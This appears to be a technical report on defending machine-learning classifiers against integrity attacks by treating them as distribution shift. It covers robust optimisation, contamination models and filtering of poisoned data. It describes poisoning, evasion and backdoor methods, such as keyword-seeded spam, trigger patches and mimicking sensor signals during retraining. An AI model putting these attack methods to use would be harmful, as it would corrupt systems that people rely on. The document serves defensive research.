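# Robustness to Distribution Shift as a Defence Against Integrity Attacks on Machine-Learning Models

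## Attacks as changes in the data

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. A spam filter, for example, is fitted to many emails that people have already labelled "spam" or "legitimate", and it then assigns one of those labels to each new email. It works to the extent that new email resembles the old. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Much of it has ordinary causes, such as a clinic buying a new scanner, a change in the weather, or a website gaining users who write differently. But people can also cause it deliberately. A spammer can alter a message before sending it, or add altered examples to the data from which the filter learns. In both cases the model ends up receiving data unlike those it learned from, so researchers have proposed methods for tolerating distribution shift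 as defences against attack. It is much less obvious whether tolerating ordinary shift also limits what an attacker can do.

### What ordinary training assumes

The standard account comes from statistical learning theory, and Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, use it to describe attacks. Suppose that some fixed but unknown probability distribution D produces pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y its correct label. A loss function l measures how wrong a model h is on one pair; the simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The developer would like the model with the lowest expected loss, or risk:

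r(h) = E over (x, y) from D of l(h(x), y)

Nobody knows D, so nobody can compute this. What the developer has is a sample of n labelled pairs, the training data, and the average loss on that sample:

r̂(h) = (1/n) Σ l(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

In ordinary training, the developer chooses the model that makes this average as small as possible, which is called empirical risk minimisation. The developer then measures the model's accuracy on test data, labelled pairs kept out of training.

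In theory, there is a high probability that the fitted model's risk is within a small tolerance of the lowest risk that any model in its family can reach. This requires enough examples for the average training loss to be close to the true risk for every model in the family at once, and a training procedure that comes close to minimising that average. It also assumes that the training, test and deployment data all come from the same distribution D. If the deployment data come from another distribution D′, the relevant risk is the expected loss under D′, which the training average does not estimate. Collecting more data from D does not help, because it only improves the estimate of the expected loss under D.

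Papernot and colleagues point to a second gap, which exists even without a shift in the data. The guarantee covers average performance, so a model can be badly wrong on inputs that are rare under D. If one kind of input makes up one in a thousand under D, getting every such input wrong lowers the model's test accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point, which people are unlikely to notice. But an attacker who can turn any input into one of that kind can make the model wrong every time.

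### Integrity attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference with a system "to force it to misperform against its intended objectives" and produce predictions that suit the attacker (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It distinguishes this from an availability breakdown, which denies other users timely and reliable access to the system, and from a privacy compromise, which leaks information about the training data or the model. The 2025 edition is the latest final version. NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on 9 November, which focuses on attacks on AI agents and is open for comment until 18 December.

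An integrity attack can change the data at two points. In evasion, the attacker alters the input to a model that is already trained. Often the change is small enough that a person would not notice it or would still read the input correctly. Researchers have made a classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. If the attacker's rule Δ turns an input x into Δ(x), the data in deployment consist of pairs (Δ(x), y) instead of pairs (x, y) from D.

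In poisoning the attacker adds or alters training data. If the attacker controls a share α of the data (the contamination fraction), the training sample comes from a mixture

(1 − α) D + α Q

where Q is a distribution of the attacker's choosing. How free that choice is depends on the system. Some attackers can write the labels too, and the crudest poisoning consists of flipping them. Others control only the inputs. Vassilev and colleagues give the case of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus signatures or some other outside process supplies the label.

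In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a chosen pattern, the trigger, to some training examples and later to a test input. The first such attack, BadNets (2017), pasted a small patch onto some of the training images and changed their labels to a target class. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class and then assigned the class to any image with the patch. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

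The NIST scheme classes poisoning as an availability violation when it degrades a model on all inputs, so that people stop using it, and as an integrity violation when it targets a few chosen inputs or inputs with a trigger. The distinction is narrow because both kinds use much the same methods. It matters in practice mainly because a general loss of accuracy usually shows up in the ordinary performance figures, while a backdoor may not. A compromised model can score normally on a test set without the trigger.

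### Shifts that nobody chose

In this report, a natural shift is a distribution shift that nobody chose in order to cause errors. The main kinds differ in which part of the distribution changes. Any joint distribution of inputs x and labels y can be factored as p(x) p(y | x) or as p(y) p(x | y), and either factor in each product can change while the other stays fixed.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between input and label the same. For example, a hospital might replace its X-ray machine with one that produces darker images. A radiologist would still read each image correctly, but a model fitted to the old images has seen few or no images this dark.

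In label shift, the frequencies of the labels change while each class looks the same as before. This can do damage even when every input is familiar. Suppose a model flags 90% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. In a specialist clinic where half the patients are ill, nine in ten flags are correct. If the model is moved to general screening, where 5% of patients are ill, it correctly flags 4.5% of all patients and wrongly flags 9.5%, so only about a third of its flags are correct.

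The relation between input and label can change, which is called concept shift. For example, subscribers who once welcomed a shop's newsletter may grow tired of it and start reporting it as spam. The same text now needs a different label, so a model that still accepts it is wrong, however well it fitted its training data.

The last kind concerns spurious correlations. An input's core features determine its label, while its spurious features are only correlated with the label in the training data. If almost every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass, a model can reach a low training loss by relying on the grass, and it will then fail on a cow on a beach. The animal's shape still determines the label, but the correlation between background and label has changed. Empirical risk minimisation does not protect against this, because grass is a good predictor within the training distribution.

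Real shifts mix these kinds. A new hospital brings different machines, a different proportion of ill patients and perhaps different diagnostic habits, all at once.

### The claim that attacks are drifts

Security research and research on natural shift developed largely separately. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that occur without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy, from their taxonomy. Papernot and colleagues had connected the two subjects nine years earlier. They argued that machine learning has to be robust to "distribution drifts", meaning differences between the training and test distributions, in order to withstand integrity attacks, and that adversarial manipulations are instances of such drifts. They illustrate this with two ways of getting past a spam filter.

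In the first, the spammer adds words with pleasant associations to the message. Many filters in effect add up evidence word by word, so enough friendly words can outweigh the suspicious ones. The filter is unchanged, but the test distribution now includes spam full of words that mostly came with legitimate mail in the training data. A person reading the whole message would still call it spam, so in the terms above this is a shift in the inputs that exploits spurious features.

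In the second attack, the spammer changes the training distribution by sending many messages that all contain the same keyword and end up in the training data. The keyword separates spam from legitimate mail so well that the model can reach a low training loss by relying on it and giving little weight to other features. The spammer then sends spam without the keyword, which may be otherwise ordinary. The attacker has deliberately created a spurious correlation, similar to the one between cows and grass in images.

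This description seems right, and it is useful. It treats both poisoning and evasion as a mismatch between the distribution behind the training data and the one behind the inputs in use, and it shows which assumption of the ordinary guarantee each attack breaks. It also suggests a remedy, which is to change the training distribution to match the test distribution that the attacker will produce. In adversarial training, the developer trains the model on inputs altered to raise its loss. Papernot and colleagues interpret this as shifting the training distribution towards the data that an attacker is likely to present. In one early experiment that they report, adversarial training cut a digit classifier's error rate on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

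That only works if the defender has guessed the right distribution. In 2016 the survey advised including examples from all known attacks. The version that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues published in 2018 keeps the claim about drifts and both spam examples, but its discussion of drift no longer describes adversarial training as a change to the training distribution. It is also more pessimistic about the method, citing an evaluation in which a model trained against one way of finding harmful inputs was no longer robust when the attacker used another. It concludes that no such training can cover the whole range of possible inputs.

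### One change, or the worst of many

If every attack is a distribution shift, then a model that tolerated every shift would withstand every attack. Real methods tolerate only some shifts, and Papernot and colleagues do not settle whether those include the ones an attacker would choose. A natural shift is one change that happens to occur, whereas an attacker searches the available changes for the most harmful one. If a model handles all but one of a thousand possible alterations to an input, an alteration chosen uniformly at random will defeat it one time in a thousand, but an attacker who can find the bad one will defeat it every time.

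An attack on an image can change a model's output far more than random noise of the same size, even when the model is very simple. Suppose a model scores an image by multiplying each of its d pixels by a weight and adding the results, where each weight is either w or −w. Let every pixel change by at most ε. If random noise moves each pixel up or down by ε, independently and with equal probability, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about √d · w · ε. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can move every pixel by ε in the harmful direction, which moves the score by d · w · ε. For an image of 10,000 pixels, that is a hundred times as far, although no pixel has changed by more than it did under the noise. Good results on noisy images are therefore weak evidence that a model will withstand the attack.

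The defender's task is harder because the attacker moves second. Papernot and colleagues describe evasion as a game in which the defender publishes a model h and the attacker, who can see h, then chooses the alteration Δ at some cost. The test distribution therefore depends on the model. A spammer whose messages are rejected will try other words, whereas the shift caused by a new camera is not a response to the classifier. The defender's training problem now contains the attacker's problem and is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

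They also show that matching the training distribution to the attack can fail even when the defender guesses correctly. In the milder case an attack hurts the deployed model, and another model of the same family would cope; gathering data from the attacked region then helps. In the harsher case the attack moves the data to a place where every model in the family does worse, by at least some margin g, than the best model does on ordinary data. If L is that best ordinary loss and an attacker turns up with probability q, any model the defender chooses has an expected loss of at least

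(1 − q) L + q (L + g) = L + q g

If the ordinary error rate is 2%, the margin is 20 percentage points and an attacker is present one time in ten, the floor on the error rate is 4%, whatever data the defender collects. Getting below it requires a richer family of models and more data to fit one. The theorem assumes that such an attack exists. The paper argues from an illustration that such attacks are probably common, but leaves open when one is within an attacker's means.

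Real attackers do not always search hard for inputs that fool a model. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation, and a bad screenshot can accidentally change an image in similar ways. Tolerance of natural shift might well offer some protection against such attackers.

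Adapting to natural shift can also create an opening for attackers. Signals in an industrial plant drift as it operates, so operators often retrain their cyberattack detectors on data collected during operation. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can exploit this by imitating the signals of corrupted sensors during the retraining period. The detector learns to accept these signals and then misses the real attack.

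## Stating which changes the model must survive

No model can survive every shift. If the deployment data could be anything at all, they could be the test set with every label reversed, and a model that had always been right would always be wrong. A defender therefore has to start by writing down which changes the model must tolerate and how large they may be. The usual tool is an ambiguity set, a set of distributions near the observed one. Write D̂ for the observed distribution, which gives weight 1/n to each of the n training examples, and D′ for a distribution that the model might meet in use. Most ambiguity sets are balls of the form

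U = {D′ : distance(D′, D̂) ≤ ρ}

where ρ is the radius. If the deployment distribution lies in U, the model's expected loss in use is at most its worst expected loss over U. If it lies outside, the defender has no such bound. The choice of distance matters as much as the radius, because each distance suits some attacks and misses others.

### Replacing part of the data

One approach limits only the fraction of the data that the attacker controls. The poisoning mixture from the previous section, (1 − α) D + α Q, is the model Peter Huber proposed in 1964. It fits an attacker who submits examples to a public collection but cannot alter anyone else's. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* that such an attacker can add to the distribution but cannot subtract from it.

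Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, use a stronger model that is now standard in robust statistics, the branch of statistics concerned with contaminated data. The attacker inspects N clean examples drawn from D, then replaces a share α of them, which must be below one half, with arbitrary points. This fits an insider who can edit the dataset. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 training images show an unusual road sign, and α is 0.5%. The attacker can replace all 50. Under Huber's model, about 49.75 would remain on average, because the expected number of every kind of clean example falls in the same proportion.

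Total variation distance covers both models. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event B:

TV(D′, D) = max over B of |D′(B) − D(B)|

The total variation distance between D and D′ equals the smallest share of probability that must move to turn D into D′. Huber contamination therefore produces a distribution within total variation α of the true one, and an attacker who replaces αN of N examples produces a sample within α of the clean sample, however far the new points lie from the old ones. For deployment data, a total variation ball describes an attacker, or a faulty device, responsible for a limited share of the inputs.

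### Changing the mix

A φ-divergence compares the weights that two distributions give to the same example:

div(D′, D) = E over z from D of φ(D′(z) / D(z))

Here z is an input with its label, and φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0, so identical distributions have zero divergence. φ(s) = s log s − s + 1 gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and φ(s) = (s − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. Both are infinite if D′ gives any weight to an example that has none under D, so a ball around the training sample contains only reweighted versions of that sample. Blanchet and colleagues describe an adversary who can reweight the sample only by a limited amount, and who does the most harm by raising the weight of examples with above-average loss and lowering that of the rest.

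This suits label shift and changes in the population. When the diagnostic model from the earlier example moves from the clinic (50% ill) to general screening (5% ill), the weight of each ill patient falls to a tenth of its old value and that of each healthy patient rises to 1.9 times its old value. The chi-squared divergence is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.81, so a ball must have at least that radius to include the move. But no radius is large enough to include an attack that alters pixels, because the altered images were not in the training sample. Total variation, the φ-divergence with φ(s) = ½|s − 1|, is an exception because this function grows slowly enough for the divergence to stay finite when new points are added.

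A defender who knows the relevant subpopulations can build the ambiguity set from them. If the data are a mixture Σ q_g D_g of groups g, the set contains the mixtures Σ q′_g D_g with other weights q′_g, while the distribution within each group stays fixed. Suppose 99% of the cows in a photo collection stand on grass, where the model errs 1% of the time, and 1% stand on a beach, where it errs 60% of the time. The average error is about 1.6%, but if the set allows any weights, the worst-case error is 60%, the error on the beach group. Group sets are much smaller than balls over single examples, so they make training less pessimistic. However, someone must have thought of the groups and recorded them, and the sets cover only attackers who choose which kind of input to send, such as a fraudster who notices that a filter is poor at one language.

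### Moving the inputs

Wasserstein distances take account of how far data move. A transport plan between D and D′ pairs the probability in one with the probability in the other, like instructions for reshaping one pile of sand into another. If dist(z, z′) is the distance between two examples, the Wasserstein distance of order p is

W_p(D, D′) = min over plans of (average of dist(z, z′)^p)^(1/p)

For p = 1, this is the average distance moved under the plan that minimizes it. Higher values of p give long moves more weight. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) sets the distance between examples with different labels to infinity, which describes an attacker who can alter inputs but not their true labels.

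Research on evasion usually starts from a simpler rule: the attacker may change every input x by any δ of size at most ε, the perturbation radius. The defender then faces the loss

E over (x, y) from D of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of l(h(x + δ), y)

This looks different from an ambiguity set, because the maximum is over changes to a single input and not over distributions. In fact it is the worst loss over a Wasserstein ball of infinite order, as Mehrabi and colleagues note. As p grows, W_p approaches W_∞, the longest move in the plan that keeps its longest move as short as possible. The equivalence then takes two steps:

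1. Suppose the attacker moves every input by at most ε. Pairing each input with its altered version gives a plan with no move longer than ε, so the altered distribution lies in the W_∞ ball of radius ε. The worst loss over the ball is therefore at least as high as the loss that this attacker causes.
2. Take any D′ in the ball. Some plan pairs each example in D′ with an example in D no more than ε away, and its loss cannot exceed the highest loss within ε of that partner. Averaging over all pairs shows that the expected loss under D′ is no higher than the loss from attacking every input separately.

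Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, stress that W_∞ depends only on the longest distance that any data moves, not on how much data moves that far. They also show that W_p never decreases as p increases. An order-1 ball of radius ε therefore contains every attack available to the fixed-radius attacker and many others, such as one that leaves 99% of inputs unchanged and moves the other 1% by 100ε.

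### Two attackers

In this example, two attackers separately alter a dataset of 1,000 inputs. Attacker A moves every input by 0.01. Attacker B replaces ten inputs with points that are each 50 away from the input they replace and at least 50 away from every other original input. The table gives the distance between the original and altered data, assuming none of A's altered inputs coincides with an original.

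| Distance | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1 | 0.01 |
| Wasserstein, order 1 | at most 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Wasserstein, order 2 | at most 0.01 | 5 |
| Wasserstein, infinite order | at most 0.01 | 50 |
| Kullback–Leibler | infinite | infinite |

B's order-1 Wasserstein distance is the share of the data moved times the distance moved, 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. A defender who expects B might choose a total variation ball of radius 0.01, which does not contain A's altered data. Including that data would require a radius of 1, and a ball that large contains every distribution. A defender who expects A might choose an order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius 0.01, which does not contain B's altered data. Including it would require a radius 50 times larger, which would also allow an attacker to move every input by 0.5. A guarantee against "shifts of size 0.01" therefore means very little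 unless the defender states which distance the guarantee uses.

A set with two sizes can hold both attackers without becoming so large. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use

U = {D′ : some plan moves at most a share ρ of the data further than ε}

They prove that one can reach every distribution in this set by moving each point by at most ε and then replacing a share ρ of the points. With ε = 0, the set is the total variation ball, and with ρ = 0, it is the infinite-order Wasserstein ball. Setting both to 0.01 covers A, B and an attacker who does both.

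The two sizes affect an error margin differently. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on safe planning, uses the set to correct such a margin, defined as the value that a chosen proportion of past errors did not exceed. To keep a 90% margin valid with ρ = 0.01, the planner takes the 91st percentile of past errors instead of the 90th and adds the largest change in the error score that a move of ε could cause. A small ρ widens the margin only slightly if the errors have short tails, while the amount ε adds depends on how steeply the score changes with the input.

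*Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* (2024) traces the combined model to Zhu, Jiao and Tse, who took the idea from chained perturbations in computer vision. *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (2024) also combines the two kinds of change, but limits the average local move instead of the longest one. In both papers, ε is the share of corrupted data and ρ is the distance, the reverse of the usage in Aolaritei and colleagues.

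### Before or after training

The same ball can call for opposite defences, depending on when the change happens. Blanchet and colleagues explain this by the order of moves in a game. Suppose first that the training data are clean and the change comes later, as when a spammer rewords messages to get past a finished filter. As in the evasion game described earlier, the attacker moves second and picks the worst distribution for the defender's model h. That leads to distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which has a min-max form:

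min over h of max over D′ in U of E over z from D′ of l(h, z)

Now suppose that an attacker has already contaminated the training data, while the data in use will be clean. This time the attacker has moved first and the defender can see the result. The defender's task is to work out which clean distribution could lie behind the contaminated sample. Blanchet and colleagues call the set of candidates the rectification set, R, and the defender chooses the most favourable member of it:

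min over h of min over D′ in R of E over z from D′ of l(h, z)

They describe the min-max approach as pessimistic and the min-min approach of robust statistics as optimistic.

A small calculation shows how far apart the optimist's and the pessimist's answers can be. Suppose that 99 of 100 measurements are 10 and one is 1,000, and the task is to choose the number with the lowest average squared error. Ordinary training gives the mean, 19.9. Let both U and R contain every distribution reachable by shifting 1% of the weight among the observed values. The optimist moves the weight of the 1,000 to 10 and gets 10. The pessimist assumes that values of 1,000 will become twice as common and gets 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 29.8. If the extreme value was poison, DRO has doubled its weight. But the optimist has discarded the only example of a rare case that may be genuine and become more common in use.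 The defender cannot tell from the measurements alone which it was, and so needs to know where they came from.

Li and colleagues give the general sensitivity of distributionally robust optimization (DRO) to outliers as a reason for caution about using it on untrusted data. Some uncertainty sets based on φ-divergences provably give extreme points more weight. A defender who uses such a method to protect a minority group may also amplify any data an attacker has planted in that group.

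The timing of an attack also affects what the attacker knows. In *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (2024), Blanchet, Li and colleagues observe that an attacker who acts after training may have full access to the model, whereas one who acts before training cannot know which model the defender will select. This uncertainty helps the defender, but it is easy to overestimate how much, because an attacker who knows the training procedure can run it on poisoned data and examine the resulting model.

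Backdoors need changes both before and after training, so they do not fit neatly into either the min-min formulation, which assumes clean data in use, or the min-max formulation, which assumes clean training data. If the defender completely undid the poisoning, the trigger would be just another odd pattern in the input, so the poisoning stage seems the natural place to stop a backdoor. A defender who cannot be sure of removing all the poisoning has to specify both changes.

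*Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (2023) handles both changes with a single ambiguity set around the contaminated data, with one limit on Wasserstein movement and another on total variation contamination. Li and colleagues object that such formulations often treat outliers in the training data as if they were outliers in the test data, and that the guarantees can worsen as the number of input features grows. They model the two changes separately. An attacker corrupts a share α of the training sample, and the model must then do well on every distribution within Wasserstein distance ρ of the clean distribution, which the defender never sees.

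They also propose two checks for any combined formulation: it should reduce to ordinary learning from contaminated data when ρ = 0 and to ordinary DRO when α = 0. Many earlier formulations fail at least one. Separating the changes also seems the better practice because the limits on them usually come from different facts about the system.

### Choosing the size

For poisoning, the size of the change is the contamination fraction α, the share of training data the attacker controls, which depends on how the operator collects data at least as much as on the attacker. Suppose a spam filter trains on a million messages labelled by users, and the operator accepts at most ten labels from each account. An attacker who can run 500 accounts controls at most 5,000 messages, so α is at most 0.5%. Without the cap on labels per account, the operator could not calculate this limit from the number of accounts.

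The radius that describes an evasion attacker depends on the distance used. If an attacker controls 10% of the inputs and can move each by up to 2 units, the total variation is at most 0.1, the order-1 Wasserstein distance at most 0.2, the order-2 distance at most √0.1 × 2 ≈ 0.63, and the infinite-order distance at most 2. These limits describe the same attacker, but their guarantees are not equally useful. Suppose the attacker sends only one input in 10,000. The total variation radius is then 0.0001, so the average error rate can rise by at most 0.01 percentage points, even if every attack succeeds. That guarantee is of little use to a bank if the attacked inputs are all large fraudulent transfers. The infinite-order radius is still 2 however few inputs the attacker controls, so it is a good choice when a single successful attack does serious harm.

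What the defender knows about the attacker can change the shape of the set as well as its size. In an investment example from Blanchet and colleagues, the defender counts a change in an asset's returns as a shorter move if the market expects that asset to be volatile. A spam filter could use the same idea. A spammer can easily change a word but will find it hard to acquire a sender address with ten years of normal use, so a change to the address should count as a much longer move.

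Because of sampling error, D̂ differs from the true distribution even without an attack. A radius that only had to cover sampling error could shrink as the data grow, but one that allows for a real shift cannot shrink in the same way. Blanchet and colleagues say that choosing the radius depends on how much risk the defender will accept, so it is not purely a statistical problem. Making the ball large enough to contain the true distribution is also not always practical. With d input features, the order-1 Wasserstein distance between a sample of n points and its source typically shrinks like n^(−1/d), so with ten features, reducing it tenfold takes ten billion times as much data. A Kullback–Leibler ball around the sample never contains a true distribution with a continuous density, however large the radius. Blanchet and colleagues describe a less demanding rule, which is to choose the smallest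 radius at which the ball contains, with high probability, some distribution whose best model is also the best model for the true one.

A set that is too small leaves real attacks outside the guarantee, and how much this matters depends on the distance used to define the set. With total variation, if the loss lies between 0 and 1, each further percentage point of replaced data adds at most 0.01 to the worst expected loss. With a fixed radius that limits how far each input can move, the loss can rise abruptly. Suppose that one class of inputs lies at −1 on a line, an equally common class lies at +1, and the model divides them at 0. Increasing the distance an attacker can move each input from 0.99 to 1.01 raises the error rate the attacker can cause from 0 to 100%.

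The same example shows what happens when the set is too large. If the defender requires the model to survive moves of 1.01, an attacker can move inputs from both classes to 0, where the model must give them the same label. No model can then guarantee an error rate below 50%. A model that always gives the same answer achieves this figure, but it is also wrong on half of all ordinary inputs. Kuhn and colleagues similarly report that, as the radius of a Wasserstein ball grows without limit, the best investment policy is to divide money equally among all available assets, whatever their past returns. An oversized rectification set causes the opposite failure, because the optimist can explain away any data that the model fits badly and report a loss of zero.

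Between these extremes, a larger radius often reduces accuracy on ordinary data. Mehrabi and colleagues prove that in linear regression this trade-off remains even with unlimited data and computing power. But when a linear classifier separates two Gaussian clusters and the perturbation is measured by Euclidean distance, they find that the trade-off disappears, and a single model is best both with and without an attacker. The defender can only learn how much accuracy a given system loses by training it at several radii and comparing the results on ordinary and attacked data. The largest radius that keeps accuracy acceptable may still be smaller than what the attacker can reach, in which case the defender has to restrict the attacker by other means, such as limiting who can submit data. If nothing limits the test data, no useful ambiguity set exists, and the model needs a way to decline to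 answer.

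## Limiting the influence of poisoned training data

A defender who has estimated the contamination fraction α still has to fit a model to data that include the poison. Ordinary training handles such data badly because it minimises an average, and one extreme value can move an average by any amount. Since the 1960s statisticians have developed robust estimators, whose results change by only a limited amount when a limited fraction of the data is bad.

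Suppose 100 sensor readings lie around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker replaces five of them with 1,000. The mean jumps from 10 to (95 × 10 + 5 × 1,000) / 100 = 59.5. The median, the middle value of the sorted readings, rises only to about 10.07, because the false readings shift the middle by two or three places. A trimmed mean that drops the five highest and five lowest readings and averages the other 90 comes to about 10.1. Neither the median nor the trimmed mean would change if the false readings were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000.

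*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) informally defines an estimator's breakdown point as the fraction of the data that an attacker would need to control to corrupt the result completely. It is zero for the mean, since one false reading is enough however many readings there are, and one half for the median. The trimmed mean above breaks down as soon as the attacker controls more than 5% of the readings. With six false readings of 1,000 each, one survives the trimming and raises the estimate to 21, and a larger false value would raise it further. Robustness also reduces precision somewhat. On clean Gaussian (bell-shaped) data, the median needs about 57% more readings than the mean to be equally accurate.

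### A limit that more data cannot remove

A robust estimator still makes some error below its breakdown point, and collecting more data does not remove that error if the attacker controls the same share, α, of the new data. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain why using two Gaussian distributions whose means differ by an amount of order α. An attacker can add different poison to each so that the two mixtures are identical, and then no amount of data can show which mean is the true one.

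Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved a similar limit for classifiers. In their model, an attacker with unlimited computing power replaces each training example with probability α. They show that no learner can guarantee an error rate below

α / (1 − α)

The proof constructs two situations that produce the same training data. For example, a spam filter may face two disputed topics, loan offers and job offers. In situation A, loan offers are spam and job offers are legitimate, and in situation B the reverse is true. In each situation, the topic that is spam makes up a share e of unpoisoned spam, and the rest is spam that any candidate filter would catch. The attacker fills the poisoned share α of the spam examples with the legitimate topic. The spam topic then makes up (1 − α)e of the spam examples and the legitimate topic makes up α. These shares are equal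 when e = α / (1 − α).

If α is 5%, e is about 5.26%, and in both situations the spam examples are 90% undisputed spam, 5% loan offers and 5% job offers. The attacker does the same with the legitimate examples, so the learner cannot distinguish A from B. Whatever labels it gives the two topics, in at least one situation it misclassifies about 5.26% of either all spam or all legitimate mail.

The limit holds for any number of examples and almost any family of rules. It also roughly matches the poisoning rate that learners can tolerate. Kearns and Li show that, for a finite family, choosing the rule that disagrees least with a large enough sample achieves an error e whenever α is below e/4, although finding that rule may take impractically long. Getting closer to the limit also requires more data. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, if the poisoning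 rate is Δ below the highest tolerable rate, the number of examples needed includes a term proportional to 1/Δ², so halving the gap quadruples that term.

Poisoning can impose a much higher minimum error on a learner trained on examples of only one class, as many anomaly detectors are. Kearns and Li study rules that require some combination of n yes-or-no features. They show that a learner trained only on positive examples cannot reliably guarantee an error below (n − 1)α, where α is the poisoned fraction of the training data. With 21 features and 1% poisoned data, this minimum is 20%.

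Random label errors do far less damage than deliberate poisoning. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) recounts that many efficient algorithms can still reach any desired accuracy when labels are wrong at random, given enough data and an error rate clearly below one half. An algorithm's tolerance of random errors is therefore poor evidence that it can tolerate poisoning.

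In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) describe a small experiment in which the classifier that coped best with random label errors gave no protection against a backdoor. They trained three kinds of classifier on 8,000 images of handwritten digits. When they gave 20% of the images random wrong labels, logistic regression, a linear model, lost 7 percentage points of accuracy, while a random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost less than one. They then planted a backdoor. The random forest gave the attacker's chosen answer for every test image with the trigger, even when only 5% of the training data was poisoned, and its accuracy on ordinary images stayed within half a percentage point of normal.

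### Why the median fails in many dimensions

Modern models have thousands of parameters or more, so the defender has to estimate many numbers at once. Suppose the task is to estimate the mean of honest data points with d coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1. The obvious approach is to take the median of each coordinate separately, which gives an error of order α in each one. The total distance from the true mean is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, so it can be of order α√d. With 5% of the data poisoned and 10,000 coordinates, an error of about 0.07 in each coordinate becomes a total error of almost 7. Diakonikolas and Kane note that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can do just as badly.

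Removing distant points does not solve the problem either. A clean point typically lies about √d = 100 from the mean, because its small deviations in 10,000 dimensions add up. The attacker can place all the poison 100 from the mean in the same direction. None of these points is unusually far out, but together they move the mean by 0.05 × 100 = 5.

Another classical method, RANSAC, fits a model to many small random subsets in the hope that at least one contains no poison. A model with 500 parameters needs at least 500 points, and if 5% of the data is poisoned, the chance that 500 random points are all clean is about seven in a trillion. The Tukey median, which in effect checks every direction, has an error of order α for Gaussian data. However, computing it is NP-hard in general, and the known approximations get worse as the number of dimensions grows.

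### The filter

In 2016 Diakonikolas and colleagues presented the first efficient method whose error does not grow with the number of dimensions. It relies on the fact that poison has to leave a mark on the variance if it moves the mean. Suppose it moves the mean by δ in some direction. The poisoned points make up only a share α of the data, so on average they must lie at least δ/α from the true mean in that direction. They therefore contribute at least

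α × (δ/α)² = δ²/α

to the variance there. In the example above, δ is 5 and the contribution is 500, while honest data would have a variance of 1. No single point looks strange, but the group is easy to detect.

The filter uses this in a loop:

1. Remove any points so far from the rest that they could not plausibly be honest.
2. Compute the mean of the remaining points and their covariance matrix, which gives the variance in every direction.
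3. Find the direction with the largest variance.
4. If that variance is close to what honest data would produce, stop and return the mean.
5. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the centre in that direction. Find a cut-off beyond which there are many more points than honest data would have, remove those points and go back to step 2.

For Gaussian data, Diakonikolas and Kane prove that fewer than a third of the points removed in each round are honest, so the data become cleaner every time. If the defender knows only that the variance of the honest points is bounded, there is no precise expectation for step 5, but the algorithm can draw the cut-off at random so that it removes, on average, at least as many poisoned points as honest ones.

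The filter does not try to find all the poison. Poisoned points scattered in random directions may look exactly like honest data, but their effects on the mean largely cancel out, so they can stay. Some harmful poison also escapes. An attacker who can replace honest points can delete the most extreme ones in a chosen direction, which lowers the variance there by about α log(1/α), or 0.15 when α is 5%. Poison that adds a similar amount can therefore go unnoticed. Setting δ²/α equal to α log(1/α) gives an error of

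δ = α √log(1/α)

which is about 0.09 here. The table compares the methods at α = 0.05 and d = 10,000, leaving out constant factors.

| Method | Order of the worst error | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | unlimited | unlimited |
| Mean after removing distant points | α√d | 5 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | α√d | 5 |
| Filter, only a bound on the honest variance | √α | 0.22 |
| Filter, Gaussian data with known covariance | α√log(1/α) | 0.09 |
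| Lowest possible for any method, Gaussian data | α | 0.05 |

For Gaussian data, the filter needs on the order of d/α² samples to achieve these guarantees, which is 4 million in this example, again ignoring constants. Memory is also a concern, because the covariance matrix alone has 100 million entries. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that reads each point once and reduces the memory needed to roughly the size of a single data point, up to logarithmic factors. However, it needs on the order of d²/α² samples, or 40 billion here.

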